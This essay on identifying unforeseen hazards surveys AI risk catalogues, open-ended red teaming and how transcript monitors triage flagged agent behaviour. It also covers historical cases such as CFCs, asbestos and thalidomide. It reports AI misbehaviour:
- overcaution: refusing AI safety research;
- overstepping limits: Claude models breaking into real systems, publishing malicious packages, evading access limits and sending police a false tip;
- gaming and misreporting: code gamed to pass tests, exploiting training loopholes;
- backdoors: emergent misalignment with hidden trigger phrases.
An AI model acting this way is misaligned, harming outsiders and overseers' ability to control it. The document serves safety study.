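The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents, and that the most recent numbered version, in December 2025, added nine documents and about 200 entries. Each mention of a hazard counts as an entry, and several documents may name the same hazard, so the number of entries doesn't show how many new hazards people discovered. The best single list may have improved. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, said of the first version that even the most thorough document missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them. A document that covers 20 of 24 subdomains misses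 about 17%, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

A developer that used the 24 subdomains as a checklist, as Slattery and colleagues recommend, would probably find something it had left out. But they built the subdomains by adjusting an existing classification until it fitted the entries they had collected, so a hazard absent from all 74 documents does not affect the coverage figures. A document with a perfect score would include something from every subdomain that earlier authors had thought of, but *U* would be as uncertain as before.

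### Recorded AI incidents and earlier lists

Incidents provide a check that does not depend on what earlier authors wrote. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares 869 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, with the risks in an earlier version of the MIT repository and those that developers describe in model cards, the documents that accompany models on Hugging Face. Malicious use accounted for 22% of the incidents, 17% of the risks in the repository and 4% of those in model cards. Misinformation accounted for 13% of the incidents, 6% of the risks in the repository and 10% of those in model cards.

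Rao and colleagues call these categories blind spots. Their percentages measure emphasis, though, and a hazard with 4% of the mentions was still identified. Vagueness may be the more serious problem. One model card for a video generator listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, which could lead to fraud, political deception or nothing, and would not help anyone design a safeguard. Many developers had not tried to identify risks. About 85% of the 64,116 model cards with a risk section had nothing substantive in that section, and most of those still contained the unedited template.

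Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, tested more directly whether earlier lists had left anything out. They combined two published taxonomies of harm, then went through 499 reported incidents involving generative AI and added a category whenever an incident did not fit. Of the resulting 41 harms, only one, which they named "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the earlier literature they reviewed. Several magazines, for example, had closed online submissions because they received more poor AI-written stories than their editors could handle.

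One new harm in 41 suggests that the earlier lists were nearly complete, but the test was easy. One of the two starting taxonomies had already been tried out on reported incidents, so it was not a forecast. New events can also fit into broad categories even if no one foresaw them. And the databases define an incident as a single event, which excludes harms that build up over years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking. Li and colleagues add that companies have little reason to publish problems they find during development.

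The list of causes needed much more work than the list of harms. Li and colleagues started from an earlier taxonomy of AI failures that covered only engineering, and had to add categories because so many incidents came from the way people used a system. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, more than any other cause. Fraud and defamation were already on the lists of harms, but an analyst using the engineering taxonomy would have found no entry for their most common cause. Li and colleagues attributed just six incidents to a use the developer had failed to anticipate. The true number could be much higher, because a news report about a deepfake rarely reveals what the developer expected people to do with its model.

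## Testing AI systems without a specific hazard in mind

Analysts can work from a diagram or an earlier list without using the system itself. Once a developer has trained an AI model, people can also give it tasks, watch what it does and investigate anything odd. *Open-ended testing* means examining a system without trying to confirm or rule out a hazard named beforehand. Developers call it open-ended red teaming when the testers act like attackers or troublesome users.

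A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons has fixed questions, a scoring rule and a threshold. In open-ended testing, the testers have a model, a supply of tasks and limited time, and they decide what to pursue as they go.

### From an odd result to a named hazard

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes who looked for problems in the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. Employees used the model for their own work and reported surprising behaviour through a feedback button or internal chat channels. Earlier Claude models ran or scored some of the tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. Anthropic estimates that after it releases a model, outside researchers put the equivalent of dozens of full-time jobs into looking for serious misalignment in it.

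What testers can find depends on their access. A tester who can read the model's reasoning, switch off its safeguards or give it tools may find problems that don't show up in the answers someone sees through a chat window. Anthropic also analysed conversations from a pilot release of Opus 4.6, using data that people had agreed to share. Ordinary users help because they bring tasks that professional testers would not think of.

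Evaluators keep the prompts in a targeted test the same so that they can compare models, but open-ended testers need to change their prompts. Anthropic generates many of its test scenarios from scratch for each run and can adapt them when a model does something surprising.

Suppose a tester asks an AI agent to book a meeting room, and the agent cancels a colleague's booking to free one. The tester would repeat the task to see whether this was a fluke, then change one detail at a time, such as telling the agent to ask first or replacing the meeting room with an operating theatre that a surgeon has reserved. If the behaviour persists, the tester can describe it in general terms, such as "takes shared resources from other people to finish a task", and link it to a harm, such as a cancelled operation. An evaluator can then measure how often it happens. Anthropic gives a similar reason for collecting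 case studies of misbehaving agents: examples of an agent altering records or mislabelling a transcript help researchers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

Most oddities never get a close look from a person, because people cannot read everything. At the time of Anthropic's Risk Report, an AI model checked a sample of Claude's work as a coding agent inside the company and flagged roughly 10,000 cases a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and a third tool summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Anthropic says it is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe. That is a sensible way to ration staff time, but it could miss hazards no one has yet named, because nobody has worked out how they would lead to catastrophe.

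Testers may also sense a problem without getting anyone to act on it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, the results it did measure looked good, and it released the update. Researchers had studied sycophancy for years, but nobody connected the concept with the testers' unease firmly enough to stop the release.

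Open-ended testing also has no natural end. If a model does something in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in one run in five, testers have an 89% chance of seeing it in ten runs. If it occurs in one run in 100,000, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing it in 10,000 runs, yet a model that handles ten million tasks a day would do it about a hundred times a day. These chances also assume that the test tasks resemble real use and that somebody recognises the behaviour when it occurs. In practice, testers usually stop because the release date has come or because they have stopped finding anything new, and neither is good evidence that there is nothing left to find.

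### Why contact with a system can supply new concepts

Becquerel left uranium salts on a wrapped photographic plate in a dark drawer, expecting little to happen without sunlight, and found a strong image when he developed the plate. Physicists came up with the concept of radioactivity only afterwards, to explain what he had observed.

Testing without a specific hazard in mind is well suited to finding unnamed hazards in AI models, because a model's behaviour results from training and developers do not write it down in advance. A model may therefore behave in ways that appear in no design document and that no analyst could have put in a diagram. A tester who encounters such behaviour can describe it without having imagined it first.

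Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, similarly argued in the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* that a team would never come up with some unknown unknowns "when just sitting in the room and thinking deeply". He said that OpenAI therefore releases models carefully and learns from how people use them. Like learning from accidents, this works only if people can recover from the first harm.

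Vending-Bench 2 measures how well a model runs a simulated vending machine business. It is not meant to assess alignment, but during the test Anthropic's Opus 4.6 behaved in mildly concerning ways that the company would not have anticipated from its main alignment tests. During training, the model would also work out that one answer to a maths or science question was correct, go through confused or distressed-seeming loops of reasoning, and then give a different answer. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and does not link it to any particular harm, but other researchers can now use the description to look for it.

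### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported a more serious surprise in *Emergent Misalignment*. They found it by accident, after studying whether language models can describe habits picked up in training. Some of their models had learned to write insecure code, and these rated themselves low on alignment with human values. The team then checked whether the ratings were accurate.

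Betley and colleagues used *fine-tuning*, in which developers train a finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of their 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contain nothing about violence, politics or the place of AI in society. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests, as one would expect.

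The team then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or which historical figures it would invite to dinner. In some answers, it called for AI to enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders, or suggested dangerous activities to a bored user. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, so the 20% figure partly reflects the choice of questions. In the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, the rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

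*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect did not arise when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The teaching code was equally flawed, but the assistant was not deceiving anyone. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect, and the apparent intent behind it seems to matter. The models that did show the effect still refused most directly harmful requests, unlike models that have simply lost their safety training.

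Before publishing, the team gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real ones with other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. This is unusually good evidence because the team collected it before hindsight could affect the answers. The respondents also had an easier task than identifying hazards, because they only had to judge results that someone had already written down. People who find a written result very surprising are unlikely to have put it on a hazard list themselves.

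Researchers could nevertheless describe emergent misalignment in familiar terms. They already knew about insecure code, fine-tuning, and models that generalize from training more broadly than their developers intended. The experiment showed that these were connected, and researchers named the phenomenon afterwards.

Later work suggests that the effect occurs in more than one model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested four model families, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba, taking 30 answers to each of the original eight questions. Alignment scores fell in all four after training on insecure code.

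This misalignment is also easy to miss. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request, and its answers to other requests were almost never misaligned unless the phrase was present. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers tried to repair an affected GPT-4o by training it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions fell to 0.1%, low enough to pass a standard test. But when they added instructions that made the conversation look like a coding session, the model again gave misaligned answers to two of the questions at a substantial rate. Even testers who work directly with a model see only the behaviour their chosen tasks bring out.

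Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from narrow training varies from question to question. They could predict some of the variation from the model's internal activity before that training. A developer could use such a method to decide where to test, but nobody had a reason to develop it until researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident.

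By February 2026, a central concern in Anthropic's assessment was a related effect, in which models sometimes learn to exploit loopholes in their training tasks and the resulting misbehaviour can spread to other situations. Anthropic called this the main way it could reasonably foresee a model acquiring dangerous, coherent goals in the near future, and described changes to its training that guard against it. About a year earlier, the researchers in the survey had found the original result hard to believe.

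### Problems that testers recorded but did not notice

In the same Risk Report, Anthropic argues that its pre-release testing is reasonably comprehensive, since the non-catastrophic problems it saw after releasing earlier models had generally also shown up in testing. One example is Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code that passed a programmer's tests without solving the problem. The closest thing to an exception that Anthropic knows of is Opus 4.5's occasional refusal, for dubious reasons, to help with AI safety research. Anthropic's own testers missed this, but AISI found it before the public release.

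This record is encouraging, and the exception is a good reason to have outside testers. But Anthropic does not say how many problems it compared, and it relied on its own monitoring and user reports. The record would leave out any problem that nobody noticed before or after release, even though testing had missed it.

A problem can appear in testing without anyone noticing, as became clear later in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). The company found three cases in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. In one, the model published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems.

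A fourth case took longer to find. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The missing set contained an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The transcript already existed when Anthropic published its assessment of that model in February, but about seven months passed before anyone recognised what it contained.

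In all four incidents, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, first filtering for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then having Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

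Staff could have run a search like this much earlier if anyone had thought of it. Transcripts are therefore worth keeping even when nobody knows what to look for, because people can search them after someone names a hazard. But a search for web addresses is a targeted test and would not uncover a hazard that involves no internet access.

Anthropic also looked for milder cases and reported them in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe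 than the earlier break-ins.

In one case, on July 18, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic did not find out for more than two months. The company notified the police on October 7, according to *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026). Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it reviewed. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often Claude did such things, or what share of the cases testers missed at first. Anthropic had not finished its review when it published.

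Such behaviour is not always rare. To measure how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack, AISI gave it an exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI therefore also learned what the model would do without permission.

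Anthropic's February and October reports are compatible. The February report already mentioned unauthorised emails and aggressive attempts to obtain login tokens, so the general tendency was known, even if nobody had thought of a police tip form. Most of the October cases came from a review of test transcripts, which fits the claim that problems tend to appear in testing. But that claim is much less reassuring if months can pass before anyone notices the problems.

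*Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment or use unexpected internet access. Anthropic has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works reliably. Switching off access protects outsiders, but testers currently cannot observe what a model does on the real web, where the October cases arose.

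### What developers and regulators require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised a search for unknown unknowns, and OpenAI later set up a dedicated workstream for it. In a statement to the US Senate, Madry defined the workstream's subject as risks "that we might not yet realize we should be tracking". As part of this work, OpenAI ran a public contest for ideas about catastrophic misuse. Its *Frontier risk and preparedness* offered $25,000 in credits for OpenAI's models to up to ten top entries. A contest brings in people with different knowledge, but contestants can describe a danger without testing anything.

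OpenAI's current framework, from 2025, includes measurability among its criteria, so a tester who finds something strange must also find a way to measure it. Betley and colleagues could do so easily with eight questions and a scoring model. A vague feeling that a chatbot is "slightly off" would not qualify. OpenAI's separate list of areas under study partly remedies this, since a hazard can go there while researchers work out how to measure it.

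Anthropic prefers to concentrate on a few severe risks. It argues in its Risk Report that this leads to more robust safeguards, which often help against other dangers too, whereas covering many more would spread its staff too thin. History is one of its criteria for choosing risks. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or caused little damage, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. This makes Anthropic less likely to prioritize a hazard without precedents.

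The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires developers who sign it to assess the same four categories of risk that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers, and to follow a structured process to identify others. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. However, the code presents this testing as a way to understand a systemic risk better, and a developer normally has to identify a risk before evaluating it. A company could arguably comply by looking only for unexpected behaviour related to hazards it already knows about.

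Written commitments to search for unknown risks remain weak. Stelling and colleagues gave most of the twelve frameworks near-zero scores for open-ended red teaming. The median score for risk identification as a whole was 16%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 47%. They caution that scoring involves judgement and that the documents they assessed may not reflect what companies do. Anthropic's Risk Report, for example, describes much more exploratory testing than a near-zero score would suggest.

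The scores, from December 2025, are also partly out of date, because Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and had revised the new one four times by July. But a commitment has value even for a company that already does the testing, because California can fine a large developer for violating its published framework but not for dropping a kind of testing it never promised there.

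## Hazards of earlier technologies that nobody had named, and the limits of foresight

AI developers' hazard lists are too new for anyone to know what is missing from them. The hazards of older technologies have had time to emerge. For CFCs, asbestos and thalidomide, historians can date when somebody first named the danger and ask whether anyone could have named it sooner.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

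Refrigerators in the 1920s contained chemicals that could poison people or catch fire. In the 1930s, Thomas Midgley's team at Frigidaire developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that are non-toxic, do not burn and rarely react with other substances. By the early 1970s, manufacturers were making nearly a million tons a year for refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, according to Jacobsen's *Chlorofluorocarbons and Ozone Depletion*.

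Midgley's team had solved the problems people associated with refrigerants. The inertness that made CFCs safe in a kitchen created a new hazard, because it let them last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* describes how James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, found CFCs in the air over Ireland in 1970 with a very sensitive detector he had invented. He thought they would be useful for tracing winds, and in 1973 he wrote that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard".

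The American chemist Sherwood Rowland heard that nearly all of one CFC ever made still seemed to be in the air, and wanted to know what would eventually happen to it. In a short memoir, Rowland (1987) recalls that he and Mario Molina soon worked out that CFCs would survive for 50 to 150 years, until ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere broke them up and released their chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, which shields the ground from that light:

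Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Rowland and Molina first calculated that the loss of ozone would be negligible. Rowland writes that the work "suddenly took an ominous turn" when they noticed that the chlorine atom emerges from the cycle unchanged and can repeat it up to 100,000 times.

Rowland and Molina published their warning about CFCs in 1974. The United States effectively banned CFCs in spray cans from 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985, British scientists reported very large springtime losses of ozone above Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production. The Antarctic losses surprised even Rowland and Molina, who had named the hazard but included only reactions between gases in their calculations. The losses depend on reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, a mechanism that Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed in 1986.

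### Asbestos

Mining of white asbestos began in Canada in 1879. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace the first warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. In 1899, a London doctor saw a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. The doctor told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked the story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

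Insurers were quicker, and by 1918 some in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 the first British health study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of workers with at least 20 years in the job and in none with less than four. Britain introduced dust rules the next year but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

Asbestos also had hazards that Deane did not know about. Reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers appeared in the 1930s, and in 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with long exposure had ten times the usual risk. In 1960, researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that can follow a few months of exposure and takes about 40 years to appear. Britain and the EU banned asbestos completely in 1998 and 1999.

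This long delay made it hard to learn from experience. By the time doctors could count the deaths from one generation's exposure, factories had become less dusty, and managers could claim that the problem was over. Nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 to 40 years. Gee, who visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, met workers who cited the healthy pensioners at the annual party as evidence that the work was safe, which left out the colleagues who had died.

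### Thalidomide

The West German company Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. Companies eventually sold it in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations, often of the limbs, in up to about 10,000 babies.

*About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* (Ruthenberg, 2016) describes how the company tested the drug. Researchers gave it to mice and measured how much the animals moved about in a cage. Even enormous doses did not kill them, and the drug's low toxicity became a selling point. Trials on people began in 1955 but were too short to reveal long-term effects, and nobody searched thoroughly for side effects.

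The first known victim of thalidomide was born at Christmas 1956, before the drug's launch. Her father worked for Grünenthal and had given the drug to his pregnant wife. Nearly five years passed before doctors identified the cause. On November 15, 1961, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz telephoned the company with his evidence. The drug left the German market 12 days later, the day after a newspaper published his suspicions. In December, the Australian doctor William McBride reported severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy, compared with abnormalities of any kind in about 1.5% of babies generally.

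Historians disagree about whether anyone should have foreseen this disaster. *A Barrier to Understanding Teratogenicity* describes a general belief, held until the 1950s, that outside influences could not reach the womb. But Anderson (2016), in *Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored*, notes that the Edinburgh lecturer John Ballantyne had included toxic causes in his 1904 list of fetal disorders. Anderson still doubts that doctors could have avoided the disaster entirely, even if they had acted on that warning and two other early opportunities to improve drug safety.

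A search for the hazard might still have missed it. Thalidomide does not cause these malformations in mice, so a test on pregnant mice would have given false reassurance. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* argues that even today's animal data would not have settled the decision, because any drug causes birth defects in some animal at some stage of pregnancy.

Keeping records of pregnant patients would have worked much better. At McBride's rates, 50 exposed pregnancies would produce about ten affected babies, where a doctor would normally expect at most one. Ray Nulsen, an American doctor who gave out the drug for its US distributor, delivered more than a dozen malformed or stillborn babies whose mothers had taken it. He was not running a genuine trial, so he missed the chance to identify the cause first.

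### Which hazards could someone have named?

| Hazard | Technology introduced | First warning | Accepted finding | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss from CFCs | 1930s | 1974 | 1976 (theory), 1985–87 (Antarctic evidence) | US spray-can ban, 1978; Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Lung scarring from asbestos | 1879 | 1898 | 1930 | British dust rules, 1931 |
| Cancers from asbestos | 1879 | 1932 | 1955 (lung), 1964 (mesothelioma) | British and EU bans, 1998–99 |
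| Birth defects from thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 | 1961 | Withdrawal in West Germany, 1961 |

Officials knew that asbestos scarred lungs but took 33 years to act on Deane's warning, so a better risk identification procedure would have made little difference unless it also made people listen. The birth defects caused by thalidomide were conceivable, but nobody looked for them. Grünenthal withdrew the drug within two weeks of doctors naming it as the cause, so nearly all the avoidable harm came from the failure to look.

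Ozone loss from CFCs was also a conceivable hazard that nobody looked for, though it comes closest to an inconceivable one. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* says that before 1974 people did not appreciate even the possibility of an ozone hole. But the necessary ideas had been available since the 1930s. Sydney Chapman explained in 1930 how sunlight creates and destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, and in 1934 the chemists Ronald Norrish and G. H. Neville published an experiment in which chlorine and light broke ozone down. A chemist of the time could have written "chlorine from refrigerants may destroy the ozone layer", but had no reason to, because nobody was asking where a harmless gas went after it leaked. Hindsight makes the connection look much easier than it was.

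The agency's chapter draws on case studies in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which also covers hazards such as overfishing and "mad cow disease" (BSE). It distinguishes institutional ignorance, where somebody knows of a danger but the decision-makers do not, from societal ignorance, where nobody knows. Most of the cases involved some institutional ignorance, and in many, adequate information about the hazard existed well before regulators acted decisively. British officials reassured the public about BSE by citing a lack of evidence that it spread in certain ways, but nobody had done the studies that could have produced that evidence.

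These cases all involve real harms, so they cannot show how often early warnings are wrong. In the agency's second volume, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called regulatory false alarms and agreed that only four were. This is some evidence that regulators rarely act on mistaken warnings. But Hansen and Tickner did not count the many vague fears that never led to regulation, and a search for unlisted hazards would produce many of these.

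### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Brian Wynne and Andy Stirling, two scholars of science policy who helped edit the first volume, argue that officials often treat every gap in knowledge as a matter of probability. The agency's chapter adopts a distinction they have each developed. Under *risk*, people know all the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. Under *uncertainty*, they know the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. Under *ignorance*, they don't know some of the outcomes. An insurer setting premiums for car theft mostly faces risk. Scientists estimating future ozone loss in 1976 faced uncertainty, whereas Midgley had earlier faced ignorance.

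More research does not always move people steadily from ignorance towards risk. In one Canadian study of fish stocks, predictions became less reliable as researchers added more biological data to their model.

Wynne also argues that a confident estimate can rest on ignorance. When fallout from the Chernobyl reactor reached the hills of Cumbria in 1986, officials told sheep farmers that restrictions on selling their animals would last about three weeks. They based this on what they knew of radioactive caesium in clay soils, which bind it. In the peaty soil of the hills, grass kept absorbing the caesium, and on some farms the restrictions lasted for decades. The officials had not asked the farmers, who knew their land was different.

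### Why foresight may not improve enough

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is young, people could change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

CFCs fit this pattern. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *CFCs Are Invented* puts production of CFC-12 in 1931 at 545 tons. Switching to another chemical would have been cheap then, but by 1974 refrigerators and air conditioners depended on CFCs, and there was no obvious substitute. The evidence also depended on the scale of use, since Lovelock could trace CFCs across the Atlantic only because industry had released so much of them.

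The other two cases fit Collingridge's dilemma less well. Deane warned about asbestos when the industry was 19 years old and still fairly easy to control, and thalidomide was simple to withdraw even after it had been sold in dozens of countries. The dilemma is therefore a tendency whose strength depends on how much people rely on the technology. Collingridge recommended relying less on forecasting and choosing technologies that are easy to correct after a mistake.

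In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a reason to expect that experts will keep missing possibilities. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than every rival they can think of, which is sound only if they have thought of the right rivals. They have repeatedly failed to do so, even when the evidence of the time supported the missing theory just as well. Charles Darwin, for example, thought that particles from all over a parent's body gathered to form the offspring. According to Stanford, he never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably also overlooking serious alternatives.

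An engineer who declares a product safe after ruling out every listed hazard reasons in a similar way. Stanford's critics reply that modern science has far more people and better instruments, so the failures of past science are a poor guide. Stanford answers that modern funding and peer review also make scientists more conservative. Both points are plausible, but his argument is about fundamental theories, and a hazard is usually much easier to think of than a new theory of heredity. The argument is a reason to expect that any list of hazards for a new technology is incomplete, but it can't be used to estimate how many hazards are missing or how much harm they could do.

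### Reasoning about possibilities nobody can describe

Standard decision theory assumes that a person can list every relevant possibility before giving each a probability. Economists and philosophers use the term *awareness growth* for what happens when a new possibility joins the list. In a 2013 paper, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which the ratio between the probabilities of any two old possibilities, *A* and *B*, stays the same:

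*P*new(*A*) / *P*new(*B*) = *P*old(*A*) / *P*old(*B*)

Suppose a doctor in 1957 thinks a new sedative has a 2% chance of damaging nerves, a 1% chance of damaging the liver and a 97% chance of doing no serious harm. A colleague then suggests that it might damage a fetus, and the doctor gives this a 10% chance. Under the rule, the earlier figures all shrink by a tenth, to 1.8%, 0.9% and 87.3%, so nerve damage remains twice as likely as liver damage.

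Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a rational person may sometimes have to break the rule, because a new possibility can change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. The doctor might reason that a drug able to pass from the mother's blood into the fetus could also enter nerves more easily, which should make nerve damage more likely relative to liver damage. Their objection is convincing, and it means that adding an overlooked hazard to a list may require analysts to revise their estimates for hazards they have already assessed.

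The doctor can't use either side's theory to predict what the colleague will suggest. In later work, Karni and Vierø allow a person who suspects that the list is incomplete to add an outcome meaning "something I cannot describe". The person gives it a probability and a value, which may reflect fear or hope. Steele and Stefánsson discuss similar catch-all possibilities in their 2021 book *Beyond Uncertainty*. With a catch-all, someone can have a good reason to prefer the more familiar of two drugs. But the probability and value must come from outside the theory, perhaps from how often similar drugs have surprised doctors, and two reasonable people could choose very different ones.

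### Can observation supply a missing concept?

People who analyze hazards on paper, such as HAZOP teams and fault tree analysts, combine ideas they already have. Almost by definition, they cannot identify a hazard that no combination of those ideas describes. These arguments may seem to imply that no procedure of any kind can identify such a hazard.

However, the claim covers fewer hazards than it seems to. None of the three cases required a new concept, and people can often describe a harm without understanding its mechanism. Deane had no theory of how asbestos damaged lungs, but she could report that the dust was hurting people, which was enough to justify controlling it. Doing so would also have prevented many cancers that nobody had yet connected with asbestos.

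Observation is a possible exception to the strong claim, because it can lead people to a hazard even when they lack a concept for it, as it did for Becquerel. Rowland, who also started without a list of hazards, asked what eventually happens to a substance that people release, which anyone could routinely ask about every new chemical. A defender of the strong claim could reply that such a routine produces only an anomaly, and that a person must still invent the concept that explains it. This is fair, but the defender then concedes that a procedure can lead people to a hazard they could not have described beforehand.

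People who notice an anomaly do not reliably recognize it as a hazard. Lovelock had the crucial measurements and saw no danger in them. NASA's ozone satellite recorded the Antarctic losses before the British scientists published their findings. The European Environment Agency repeats a common story that researchers considered the satellite readings suspect and set them aside, but Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, found that this is only partly true.

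The software did flag any reading below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, because nobody had ever recorded a value below 200. When staff processed the data for October 1983, they noticed the large number of flagged readings and checked them against a ground station at the South Pole, which was reporting about 300 units. The satellite readings were correct, and the station's operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument. By December 1984, the NASA team trusted its data enough to submit a summary for a conference to be held the following August, but the British paper came out in May.

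Gavin blames poor communication between research groups more than the software. The staff looked into the anomaly and made a sensible check, but a single bad reference reading still delayed them by months.

### When the mere possibility of harm should count

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "mere-possibility argument" for the argument that a technology should be rejected because it might have a hazard nobody has conceived of. He points out that people can use this argument against anything, including doing nothing. Someone in 1930 could have opposed CFCs because they might do unknown harm. But keeping the old refrigerants might also have done unknown harm, besides the poisonings and fires people already knew about. The two arguments cancel out unless there is some reason to worry more about one option than the other.

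Hansson suggests checking for such symmetry by asking whether an unknown benefit is just as plausible as the proposed unknown harm, and whether the alternatives could lead to the same harm. He also proposes giving the possibility more weight when one option is more uncertain than the others, when it is novel, when its effects could spread widely or last a long time, or when it disturbs a complex system that is in balance. Physicists applied the novelty test to fears that a new particle accelerator might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Particles from space already hit the Earth with as much energy or more, so the collisions were not really new.

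The European Environment Agency proposes a similar set of warning signs for chemicals. CFCs were artificial, lasted for decades and would spread through the whole atmosphere. People knew enough about their persistence at the outset to work out that any problem they caused would take many years to go away. A regulator could have limited their release for this reason without knowing anything about ozone.

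Asbestos and thalidomide would have been harder to catch. People had known asbestos, a natural mineral, since ancient times, although its dust is permanent and industry used it on a new scale. Thalidomide was a new substance, but so is every new drug, and the body clears it within days. Its effects on a child were irreversible, but a regulator would have had to suspect those effects before counting them against the drug. The signs can also raise false alarms. Stainless steel was new in the early twentieth century, lasts for generations and is now in kitchens all over the world, but it has caused nothing comparable to ozone loss.

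## Completeness uncertainty in nuclear risk assessment

Regulators can use warning signs such as novelty and persistence to judge whether to be careful, but not how careful to be. Nuclear engineers have tried to calculate the chance of a disaster since the 1950s, so they have also had to deal with completeness uncertainty, the doubt about how much their calculations leave out.

### From an initiating event to core damage

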